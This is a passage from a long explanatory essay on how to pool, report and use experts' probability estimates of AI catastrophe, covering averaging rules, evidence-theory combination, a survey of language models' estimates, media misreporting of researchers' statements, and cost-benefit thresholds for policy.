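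*Commercial interest.* A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to call its products safe. It may also gain from calling them dangerous, since a system that could end the world sounds powerful to investors, and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals. So a listener who knows that a speaker has a financial interest still has to work out which answer would benefit the speaker.

Suppose an executive would say "safe" 95% of the time if AI were safe, and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. Hearing him say "safe" multiplies the odds that AI is safe by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06. Hearing him say "dangerous" multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 0.10 ÷ 0.05, or 2, so a statement against his interest is stronger evidence. His bias makes "safe" weak evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. The listener should return to the estimate she had before he spoke, not move to the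 opposite view.

### Five estimates, four averages

Once a listener has chosen her experts, she may want to pool their probabilities, which means combining them into a single number by a stated rule. Suppose five experts put the risk of the same event at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 99%. The table shows the result under four common rules, and how each result changes if she drops the highest estimate or replaces the lowest with one in a million.

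| Rule | All five | Without the 99% | One in a million instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 9.0% | 27% |
| Median | 10% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 4.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

To find the geometric mean of the odds, she turns each probability into odds (99% becomes 99 to 1), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability. For the geometric mean of the probabilities, she multiplies the five probabilities together and takes the fifth root.

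The mean is the right rule if one of the five experts is correct and each is equally likely to be, as with the pills from two factories. But 27% is a reasonable answer only for someone who gives the most pessimistic expert a one-in-five chance of being right. If she gives him a one-in-50 chance and splits the remaining probability equally among the other four, the weighted mean is 10.8%.

The mean also gives different results depending on whether the listener takes it before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose all five experts learn of evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. If the listener takes the mean first and then applies Bayes' rule, her estimate rises from 27% to 53%. If the experts update first and she then takes the mean, she gets 36%. She can remove this difference by giving more weight to the experts who had thought the evidence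 more likely, but then she is no longer taking a simple mean.

With the geometric mean of odds, she gets 28% in either order, which is the best argument for the rule. The rule also reflects the difference between 0.1% and one in a million, which barely affects the arithmetic mean. However, the result depends heavily on the most extreme figures, which experts find hardest to justify. If a single expert says 0%, the result is 0%, whatever the others think.

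The median protects against one person who exaggerates or types a number in the wrong box, so it is a good summary of a large survey. But it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. If the two highest answers were both 11%, the median would still be 10%, even though none of the experts would then put the risk much above that.

The geometric mean of probabilities has few advantages apart from its simplicity. It gives the listener a 4.8% chance of catastrophe and a 36.7% chance of survival, which don't add up to 100%. If she scales both up by the same factor so that they do, the chance of catastrophe becomes 11.5%, which is the geometric mean of odds. The two rules nearly agree when the probabilities are small. With 0.1%, 1% and 10%, both give about 1%.

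Anyone who publishes a pooled figure should say which pooling rule they used and list the individual estimates beside it. Readers can then see that most of the 27% comes from one person's estimate.

### Shared evidence and starting points

All four rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but the correct combined figure can fall outside that range. If one expert says 15% and another says 20%, it may be 4%, 81% or something in between.

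The low answer comes from Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine two sources in evidence theory, which is the mathematics behind Lohn's triplets of certainty and ignorance. We assume that neither expert assigns anything to ignorance.

1. Multiply the two chances of catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
2. Multiply the two chances of no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
3. Discard the remaining 0.29, which covers the combinations where the experts contradict each other.
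4. Divide what is left for catastrophe by the total that is left: 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 4.2%.

Bayes' rule gives the same 4.2% if both experts started at 50% and then saw independent evidence. In that case, one expert's evidence of safety lowered the estimate from 50% to 15%, and the other's lowered it to 20%. Someone with both sets of evidence should therefore give a lower estimate than either expert.

Now suppose they both started at 1%. The first expert's evidence must have been about 17 times more likely if a catastrophe was coming than if not, and the second's about 25 times. Together these multiply the odds by about 430, from 1:99 to more than 4:1.

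| Where both experts started | Combined estimate if their evidence is independent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 17.5% | 17% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 81% |

If the two experts had read the same papers, they would share one set of evidence, and the combined estimate should stay around 15% to 20%. Most AI experts are probably closer to this case. They read many of the same arguments, and by one reader's count, four of the seven earlier estimates in the XPT's background material were 5%.

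Few experts could say what probability they started from, either. Someone who first learned of the subject from another person's 10% estimate never had an estimate that was free of evidence. So the listener shouldn't try to calculate a figure like 4% or 81% from two published estimates. She can ask whether the second expert knows something the first doesn't. If so, and if that knowledge made the second expert more worried, the listener has a reason to choose a figure above the average of the two.

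Yager's rule, another proposal from evidence theory, treats the contradictory 0.29 as ignorance instead of discarding it. This leaves 3% certainty of catastrophe, 68% certainty of none and 29% ignorance, so Belief in a catastrophe is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. The rules differ most when experts disagree strongly. If one expert says 99% and the other 1%, Dempster's rule gives 50%, which doesn't show the conflict. Yager's gives a Belief of about 1% and a Plausibility of about 99%, so the reader can at least see that the two sources are nearly incompatible.

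But Yager's rule can treat agreement as partial conflict. If two experts both say 15%, it assigns 25.5% to ignorance, because it treats each expert's 15% for catastrophe as conflicting with the other's 85% for safety. Dempster's rule gives 3% for the same two estimates. Neither rule is a sensible way to combine estimates from two people who hold the same opinion for the same reasons.

### 241 language models

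*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides an extreme case of shared evidence. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available setting. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the researchers who answered the question in 2023 answered between 0% and 70%.

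If these 241 answers were independent judgements, their agreement would be strong enough evidence to make someone who started at 50% practically certain that catastrophe won't happen, and someone who started at 5% practically certain that it will. Both conclusions are absurd. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including articles about expert surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers probably aren't independent and may reflect an average of what people have written, together with choices developers made in training.

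Averaging many sources improves accuracy much less when they share errors. If *n* sources have errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, a standard formula puts the accuracy of their average at about that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.9, which is only a guess, averaging 241 models is about as accurate as averaging 1.1 independent ones. Human crowds have the same weakness to a lesser degree. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,580 researchers is about as accurate as averaging 10 independent ones.

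Some of the variation between models might still be informative. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk suggests that stronger models' answers may depend partly on their own abilities, but says the data don't show this. Newer models also agreed more closely, possibly because they share training data. A better test would be to train a model without any published estimates and see whether it still gave an estimate near 10%. Until someone does that, a journalist who cites the models alongside the researchers is probably counting some of the same opinions twice.

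### Should experts move towards each other?

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly. One calculates that each owes £43, and the other gets £45. On the equal-weight view, each should treat the other's answer as equally likely to be right, at least until they check. On the steadfast view, a person who has reasoned correctly may keep her answer, because someone else's mistake doesn't weaken good reasoning.

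The equal-weight view fits the restaurant case well, and it guards against assuming that the other person made the mistake. Applied to AI, it would have required the two groups in the adversarial collaboration to end up with similar estimates, at least if they regarded each other as peers. But it doesn't determine what those estimates should have been. The mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%.

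Defenders of the steadfast view point out that the evidence supports some estimates better than others, regardless of who holds them. If all the experts moved their estimates to the middle, one who had noticed something important would mostly disregard it. But an expert who has made a mistake feels just as sure that she has reasoned correctly, so she will also keep her estimate.

Both views depend on who counts as a peer. If the friend at the restaurant says each share is £450, more than the whole bill, it is reasonable to conclude that he made a mistake. Some people conclude the same about anyone who gives a 99% or a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. But an expert who stops treating people as peers because their estimates are very different from hers will never learn from large disagreements. She should judge them by things that don't depend on the disputed answer, such as their record on other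 questions, the time they have spent on this one and how fairly they can explain her view. By those standards, the sceptics and the concerned participants had good reason to take each other seriously.

It is often sensible for an expert to move her estimate part of the way toward another expert's. How far she moves should depend on what she learns from the disagreement. If the other expert knows of an experiment she missed, she should change her estimate because of the experiment. If he has the same evidence and finds it less worrying, she has learned only that a competent person can read it that way.

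### One number from the arguments, another for decisions

When experts move their estimates towards other people's, they create a problem for anyone who later pools them. Suppose a famous researcher puts the risk at 40% and three others, judging the arguments for themselves, each put it at 4%. The mean is 13%. If the three first move halfway towards the famous researcher, they each report 22%, and the mean becomes 26.5%. The famous researcher's opinion now has a weight of 62.5% in the average instead of 25%, and the person pooling the estimates can't tell.

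An expert can prevent this by reporting two numbers. Her own impression is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, as far as she can set other people's conclusions aside. Her adjusted view takes those conclusions into account, and it is the one she should act on. She might say:

> "Based on the arguments, I would put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 12%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put it at 0.38%. I take their judgement as seriously as mine, so I average the two and act on about 6%."

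The separation won't be perfect, because nobody who works on AI risk can forget every estimate she has heard. But it still helps the listener, who can pool the 12% with other people's impressions and leave out the 6%, which already takes into account the superforecasters' opinion.

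## Reporting another person's estimate

Most people hear an expert's estimate second-hand, from a reporter or newsletter writer who has reworded it. Over a few days in September 2026, several researchers spoke about AI killing everyone. One of their threads on X drew more than 170 million views, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). We can compare the researchers' original statements with how outlets reported them.

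### Who said what

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, gave one in a post that CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He used "we" only for the belief that it could happen and gave the figure as his own. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI much smarter than people acts as people intend. In a follow-up, which International Business Times quotes, he called the risk from present chatbots low and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when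 AI systems improve themselves.

On 9 September, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he believed the chance was greater than 10%. He supported 10%, not "greater than 10%", and said nobody knew how to give a sensible estimate. He also said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years but now thought it might come in ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report.

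Journalists quote higher figures from other researchers alongside these, often without their conditions. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, with no time frame. A table in Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95% but omits his condition that labs build superhuman AI with present methods. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%, but Amodei had a wider range of outcomes in mind. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* quotes him as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

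### What changed in the retelling

Some outlets attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, reported that Coxon was convinced of a 10% probability within ten years, and 凤凰网 made the same mistake. Readers weighing the speaker's knowledge and motives would then judge the wrong man. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* reports that Coxon had left Anthropic after only four months. Hubinger leads its alignment research and may have been speaking against his employer's interests.

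Reports also got the deadline wrong. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly in her opening paragraph, but a few lines later she gives his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". This is probably because Coxon's "by the end of the decade" sounds like Hubinger's "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, contains both mistakes, although the summary below it names Hubinger and gives the right deadline.

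Articles generally kept "more than 10%" in their text but were more likely to drop it from their headlines. Maxwell (2026) changed it to 10% in the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. The article's summary also added "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger hadn't stated. Scribner instead wrote that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance". A non-zero chance could be as small as one in a billion, and "acknowledged" makes an opinion sound like an admitted fact.

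Fewer reports kept the words "I personally think", though CBS News did. The news agency AFP, in a report that Prothom Alo ran as *Doomsday tech*, wrote that Hubinger was "estimating the risk at more than 10 percent", and Hindustan Times wrote that he "put" it there. Little is lost, because readers can still see that one man made the estimate. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* has "personally believes" in the text but not in the bullet points at the top, which some people will read instead. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was more careful than most and explained that Anthropic had not officially assigned any probability to extinction.

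Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes the post accurately, but its subheading compares the figure with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. Football odds draw on many past seasons, and the result is known by January. The comparison conveys the size of the number but hides how much the evidence behind the two figures differs.

Written reports, including those by NDTV and 凤凰网, kept Hinton's caveat, but the clip that spread online did not. BBC Newsnight's post, which NDTV Profit reproduces, quotes Derbyshire restating the 10%, Hinton's "Yes" and her reply, "Wow… oh my God." The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) opens with the same exchange, followed by alarmed reactions from people on X. Hinton there agrees to a number with no deadline, and gives no sign that he thinks it is a guess.

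A month later, 凤凰网 carried an article from the account 字母榜 with a headline that gave the probability of extinction as 10% to 20%. The article covers the Guardian interview in which Hinton said he was not predicting anything. He compared the number to a warning that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, which would stop most people from getting in. A reporter who passes on only the number leaves out the warning, which was his main point.

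Almost everyone repeated the word "could", which is ambiguous after a percentage. Suppose there is a 25% chance that some AI system will be able to kill everyone within ten years, and a 40% chance that it will do so if it can. The chance that AI *could* kill everyone is then 25%, and the chance that it *will* is 10%. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that it will happen, so "a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans" is clearer than "a more than 10% chance that AI could".

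Klainerman, a mathematician, objects to "predictions that AGI will soon kill us all" because he considers their certainty unwarranted. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) That is a fair objection to Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger's statement, which is compatible with a nearly 90% chance of survival.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

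Forecasting specialists can make this kind of mistake too. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from LEAP, its panel of AI experts, and reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would vote, in December 2030, for the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality.

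An expected share of a vote can be very different from a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, an expert on the LEAP panel might think there is a 10% chance of obviously rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to say progress was rapid if that happens, and 15% to say so if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The share she expects is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15%, or 22.5%, so she could answer "23%" while believing that the chance of rapid progress is 10%. The two figures would match if the panel always voted unanimously, which seems unlikely given how much its members disagree.

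The difference also affects estimates of catastrophe. The LEAP experts later put the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. With those figures, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%, and a 10% chance of rapid progress gives 2.8%.

The institute also left out the words "closest match". The rapid scenario includes AI that writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. Panellists might choose it as the nearest description of a world where AI does only some of those things. After readers pointed out both problems, the institute corrected its report, without changing the data, to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

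### What audiences make of the numbers

Derbyshire was shocked by 10%, while Lina Khan called herself an optimist at 15%. These anecdotes show that people can react very differently to similar numbers, but not which reaction is more common.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion that lasted about an hour. They chose from seven probability bands for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

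That makes the shift look larger than it was. Fifty-four people stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, calculated from band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with 9 raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them, but that is too few people to show a trend.

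The attendees chose to come, so their answers don't represent Harvard, let alone the public. Soares, the speaker, is also one of the paper's two authors. No comparison group heard a different speaker, and nobody asked the attendees again weeks later. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after listening to him, even anonymously. The question was also conditional on companies proceeding "largely unimpeded", so "a Harvard audience puts the risk at 70%" leaves out both that condition and the self-selection.

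National polls avoid some of these problems by weighting their samples to resemble the population. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The 53% is a share of people, not a probability, so it can't be reported as "Americans see a 53% chance of extinction". The poll doesn't show what percentage anyone had in mind, or whether they had thought about the question before.

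SmarterArticles also cites a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First carried out for POLITICO a few days after the September statements. Of those polled, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. The essay concludes that the week's news "did move the numbers", but the two polls asked different questions. The 63% includes 26% who called the risk "moderate". Excluding them leaves 37%, which someone could just as easily present as a fall from 53%. To measure a change, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question each time.

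None of these studies tested how people understand a reported estimate. An experiment could randomly give readers one of two versions of the same article, with or without "I personally think", then ask what they believe and whose opinion they think the number is. Until someone runs it, we don't know how much leaving out those words affects readers' understanding, but it does make the report less accurate.

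### A procedure for reporters and officials

1. *Quote the event and the deadline from the original.* Even Financial Express put quotation marks around a longer version of Hubinger's sentence that doesn't match his post. For a survey, quote the question. If the original is ambiguous, ask the speaker. A headline needs the same care. Chivers reported Paul Christiano's concern about an irreversible loss of control under a headline about human extinction, which is a different event.
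2. *Name the person and their interest.* Anthropic is expected to sell shares to the public soon, and AFP reports that some sceptics think frightening warnings make AI look like a good investment. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* relays the reply that calling your own product a potential catastrophe is hardly an obvious way to sell it. The reporter can mention the share sale without claiming to know Hubinger's motive.
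3. *Keep the hedge.* This includes "more than", "personally" and any statement that nobody knows.
4. *Say what the number rests on.* Hubinger gave reasons, but his post contains no calculation.
5. *Set it beside estimates from groups chosen in different ways.* AI researchers and professional forecasters are a better pair than two groups of safety researchers.

Applied to Hubinger's statement, the procedure might produce this:

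> "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He gave this as his own view, not that of the company, which is expected to sell shares to the public soon. He considers today's models low-risk but worries about future systems that improve themselves, which he says Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align. His post included no calculation, and nobody can check such a figure against past cases. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records."

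The later deadline in the comparison makes the disagreement wider, because extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction by 2100. But the tournament is four years old, and a reporter with more space should add that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 10% for a broader event with no deadline. Hubinger's estimate would look extreme if reported alongside only the forecasters' and typical alongside only the researchers'.

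The most important parts also fit in a headline one word longer than Maxwell's: "Anthropic researcher's own estimate: over 10% chance of AI killing all humans within 10 years".

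## Using a contested estimate in a decision

An official who hears estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe ranging from 0.12% to 20% needs to know which of them would change her decision, but she may not need to find out who is right. If a safeguard is worth its cost at both 0.1% and 20%, she can go ahead with it before the experts agree.

### Finding the threshold

Suppose a measure costs *c* and would cut the probability of a catastrophe by a fraction *r*. If the probability without the measure is *p* and the loss is *L*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth its cost when

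*p* > *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

The table applies this to a measure that costs $500 billion and cuts the risk by one-tenth. All these inputs are illustrative. The last column uses five medians from earlier sections: 0.12% (the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration), 0.38% (XPT superforecasters), 3% (XPT AI experts), 10% (AI researchers in December 2024) and 20% (the concerned group).

| Loss | Threshold | Medians above the threshold |
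|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output | 5% | 10%, 20% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.5% | 3%, 10%, 20% |
| $8,000 trillion, or 8 billion lives at $1 million each | 0.06% | All five |

The five groups answered questions about different events and deadlines, so a real calculation would need probability and loss estimates for the same event. But the table shows that the disagreement between 10% and 20% never affects this decision, and that the one between 0.38% and 3% matters only if the loss is around $1,000 trillion. Changing the loss moves the threshold by a factor of 80, so an official who spends far more time estimating the probability than the loss is probably dividing her time badly.

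The fraction *r* matters just as much. If the measure cut the risk by one-hundredth instead of one-tenth, every threshold would be ten times higher. The fraction is also hard to estimate, because AI companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them, and nobody knows how much a new rule would add to that work. The Delphi panel's figures for "dangerous capabilities" imply that cost-effective efforts would cut the risk by 44%, but its organisers described those efforts too briefly for anyone to estimate their cost.

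The decision must use the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the measure. Ana, in the earlier example, put the risk at 3% overall but at 60% if governments do nothing. A government that used her 3% and acted only on risks above 5% would reject the measure, and by her estimate the risk would then be 60%.

A threshold also helps show how much further research is worth. Suppose the official puts the risk at 4% and the threshold is 5%, so she would turn the measure down. Planned safety tests have a one-in-four chance of raising her estimate to 10% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 2%. At 10%, she would adopt the measure, because it would prevent an expected loss of $1 trillion at a cost of $500 billion, a net gain of $500 billion. Waiting for the tests is therefore worth up to 0.25 × $500 billion, or $125 billion, if the delay does no harm.

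### The case against using these estimates in public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI catastrophe may help companies and other private decision makers, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they object to governments using them. They base this objection on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

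An official who restricts what people may do has to explain why, and if she relied on a forecaster's probability, the forecaster has to supply the explanation. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore the odds. The explanation matters most when a restriction imposes a heavy burden that falls unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models, and the government would have to persuade them to make that sacrifice because of a speculative risk.

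Narayanan and Kapoor see no suitable past cases for estimating the risk of human extinction caused by AI and no reliable theory of it, so a forecaster has only her own judgement. They say that appealing to judgement merely excuses her from explaining her estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the kind of calculation in the table above. Some people count all the humans who might ever live as part of the loss from extinction. If that makes the loss a million times larger than $100 trillion, the threshold falls from 5% to one in 20 million, and almost any estimate above zero justifies the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite. They think the problem remains even if future generations are left out, because with billions of lives at stake, a 1% estimate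 with no method behind it would still support drastic steps such as stopping AI development.

They recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and believe such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

### Replies to the legitimacy argument

A government that rejects a measure is also making a judgement about the risk, because it is acting as if the risk were below the threshold. Critics also point out that not knowing the risk undermines confident claims on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. If a good policy has to help when the risk is negligible, it should presumably also have to help when the risk is high.

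In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That seems right for many laws. But a company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and liberal states often restrict activities for that reason. Whether the company or the regulator has to justify itself depends partly on how dangerous the system is, which is in dispute.

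Stating probabilities also makes officials accountable. If a minister says "we assume a 1% risk and would act at 5%", journalists, courts and the opposition can challenge both figures. A minister who says that the risk isn't urgent is also relying on a probability, but others can't challenge it because he hasn't stated it. Advice to choose policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" has the same problem if it doesn't give the range, since readers can't check a policy against it.

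But accountability doesn't justify the minister's assumption, because citizens can know exactly what it is and still have no reason to accept it. A structured argument such as Carlsmith's comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor want, since citizens can examine the reasons for each premise even though nobody can verify the probability assigned to it.

Small probabilities can matter, and engineers are right to worry about a one-in-10,000 chance that a critical part in a nuclear power station will break. A small probability is a poor guide, as in Pascal's wager, when nothing supports it and the stakes have no limit. An official can limit the stakes by counting only people alive today. In the $8,000 trillion row, however, even the sceptics' 0.12% is enough to justify the measure. The decision there depends on whether the measure would really cut the risk by a tenth, so a critic would do better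 to challenge that assumption than anyone's p(doom).

### How scientists weighed experts on Montserrat

Governments already impose heavy burdens on people because of expert judgements about rare events. In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began to erupt. Scientists advising the authorities had to estimate the chances of explosions and of hot gas and rock flowing into inhabited areas. They disagreed, and they had no formula for settling the matter. The authorities evacuated the south of the island, including the capital, and about two-thirds of the population eventually left Montserrat.

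To combine their judgements, the scientists used a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke had developed.

1. An organiser writes test questions on the same subject. She knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
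3. The organiser gives each expert a calibration score, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly.
4. She also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. She multiplies the two scores, drops anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and uses the products as weights on the real question.

Here is how it could work for three invented experts who each answer 20 test questions. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss two of the 20 true values. The calibration scores are calculated as if the true values fell evenly on both sides of the middle figures.

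| Expert | True values outside her range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Fairly sure | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Very sure | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0003 | Under 0.1% |

Cooke's method gives almost no weight to the very sure expert, although she gives the narrowest ranges and might well be the most persuasive in a meeting. The fairly sure expert gets slightly more weight than the cautious one because her narrower ranges more than make up for her extra misses.

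Montserrat is a good counterexample to the claim that governments can't legitimately act on subjective probabilities, since evacuation restricts freedom far more than most rules about software. Unlike with AI risk, though, the islanders could see the volcano, scientists could study eruptions elsewhere, and a forecast for the next few months could soon be checked against what happened. Test questions about volcanoes also resemble the questions the authorities needed to answer.

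For AI, an organiser could write good test questions about technical progress and use the results to weight experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. She has no similar questions about whether people could contain a system much smarter than themselves, and, as with track records, it is unclear whether skill in one subject would carry over to the other. She could use Cooke's weights for the steps on which she can test the experts and equal weights for the rest, but the final estimate would still depend heavily on the steps on which nobody has tested them.

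### How much risk would faster growth justify?

A threshold can also be based on the benefits of AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a "social planner", an imaginary ruler who wants the best for humanity, would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth.

One approach splits p(doom) into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), and that its goals begin well but people can't correct them later (*p*₄).

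p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. If AI is certain to arrive and the other three are 30%, 30% and 50%, p(doom) is about 20%. The totals are almost the same, but the chance that AI arrives without taking over is 25% in the first case and 70% in the second. Growiec and Prettner stress that such cases have very different economic prospects, which a single p(doom) does not show.

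The main calculation compares a world without a takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year forever. If it fails, everyone dies at once and welfare falls to zero. A planner who discounts future welfare by 3% a year decides whether to take the gamble. The highest risk she accepts depends mostly on θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

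| θ | Value of extra consumption | Highest risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls slowly | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | Every doubling adds the same amount of welfare | 45% |
| 1.5 | Falls fast enough that welfare has a ceiling | 0.28% |
| 2 | Falls faster still | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, based on studies of how individuals behave. They conclude that the planner would refuse to develop such AI unless it was almost completely safe.

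The drop from 45% to 0.28% comes from the ceiling on welfare. With θ at 1.5, welfare is 2 − 2 ÷ √*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, so welfare can't exceed 2 however rich people become. To reproduce the published results, we have to set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum, which looks like an American's yearly consumption in dollars divided by a minimum of one dollar. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the greatest possible welfare. Growth can add at most the remaining 0.5%, so no planner would risk much for it.

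A minimum of one dollar a year is far too low. Changing that figure alone to $1,000, close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, raises the accepted risk from 0.28% to about 9%. So 0.28% isn't a reliable limit for policy, though the model does support the general point that a person who values extra wealth less should accept less danger.

The result also depends on the assumptions that explosive growth happens only if AI takes over and that the planner can't wait for safer methods. If people could get much of the growth while staying in control, she would have less reason to gamble. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they use one number for attitudes to both risk and time, although the two may differ. They also acknowledge that a few political leaders or company executives with an unusual appetite for risk may make the real decision.

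Growiec and Prettner then ask how much the planner would pay to reduce the risk if nobody could stop AI. Even with θ at 1, where she would accept a 45% risk to get the growth, she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If the risk that AI has bad goals from the start and the risk that people can't correct its goals were each only 1%, she would still give up at least 10%. The world spends close to nothing on AI safety by comparison, so they call the underinvestment "colossal".

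Spending is probably too low if these risk estimates are roughly right. But the planner in the model pays to remove the risk completely, which no available spending can do. How much to spend next year depends on *r*, the amount by which the next billion dollars would cut the risk, and the model doesn't include an estimate of *r*.

Belief in a high risk can also weaken the case for spending. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines extinction risk as a source of impatience. A planner who discounts the future by 3% a year should discount it by 5% if she also believes there is a 2% chance each year that humanity dies out from other causes. A benefit 50 years away is then worth 8% of its value to her today instead of 22%.

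### Choosing without an agreed probability

Economists often call a situation risky when people know the probabilities and uncertain when they don't. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) applies this distinction to AI doom. Officials have several rules for choosing under uncertainty, and these can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a government must choose one of three policies. The first adds no new rules. The second requires independent tests and incident reports. It would cost $20 billion, cut the risk of catastrophe by 3% of its present level, and prevent $25 billion of ordinary harm such as fraud. The third caps the size of the largest AI models. It would cost $500 billion and cut the risk by 10% of its present level. A catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, and three groups of experts put the risk at 0.4%, 3% and 20%. The table shows the net benefit of each policy under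 each estimate.

| Policy | 0.4% | 3% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
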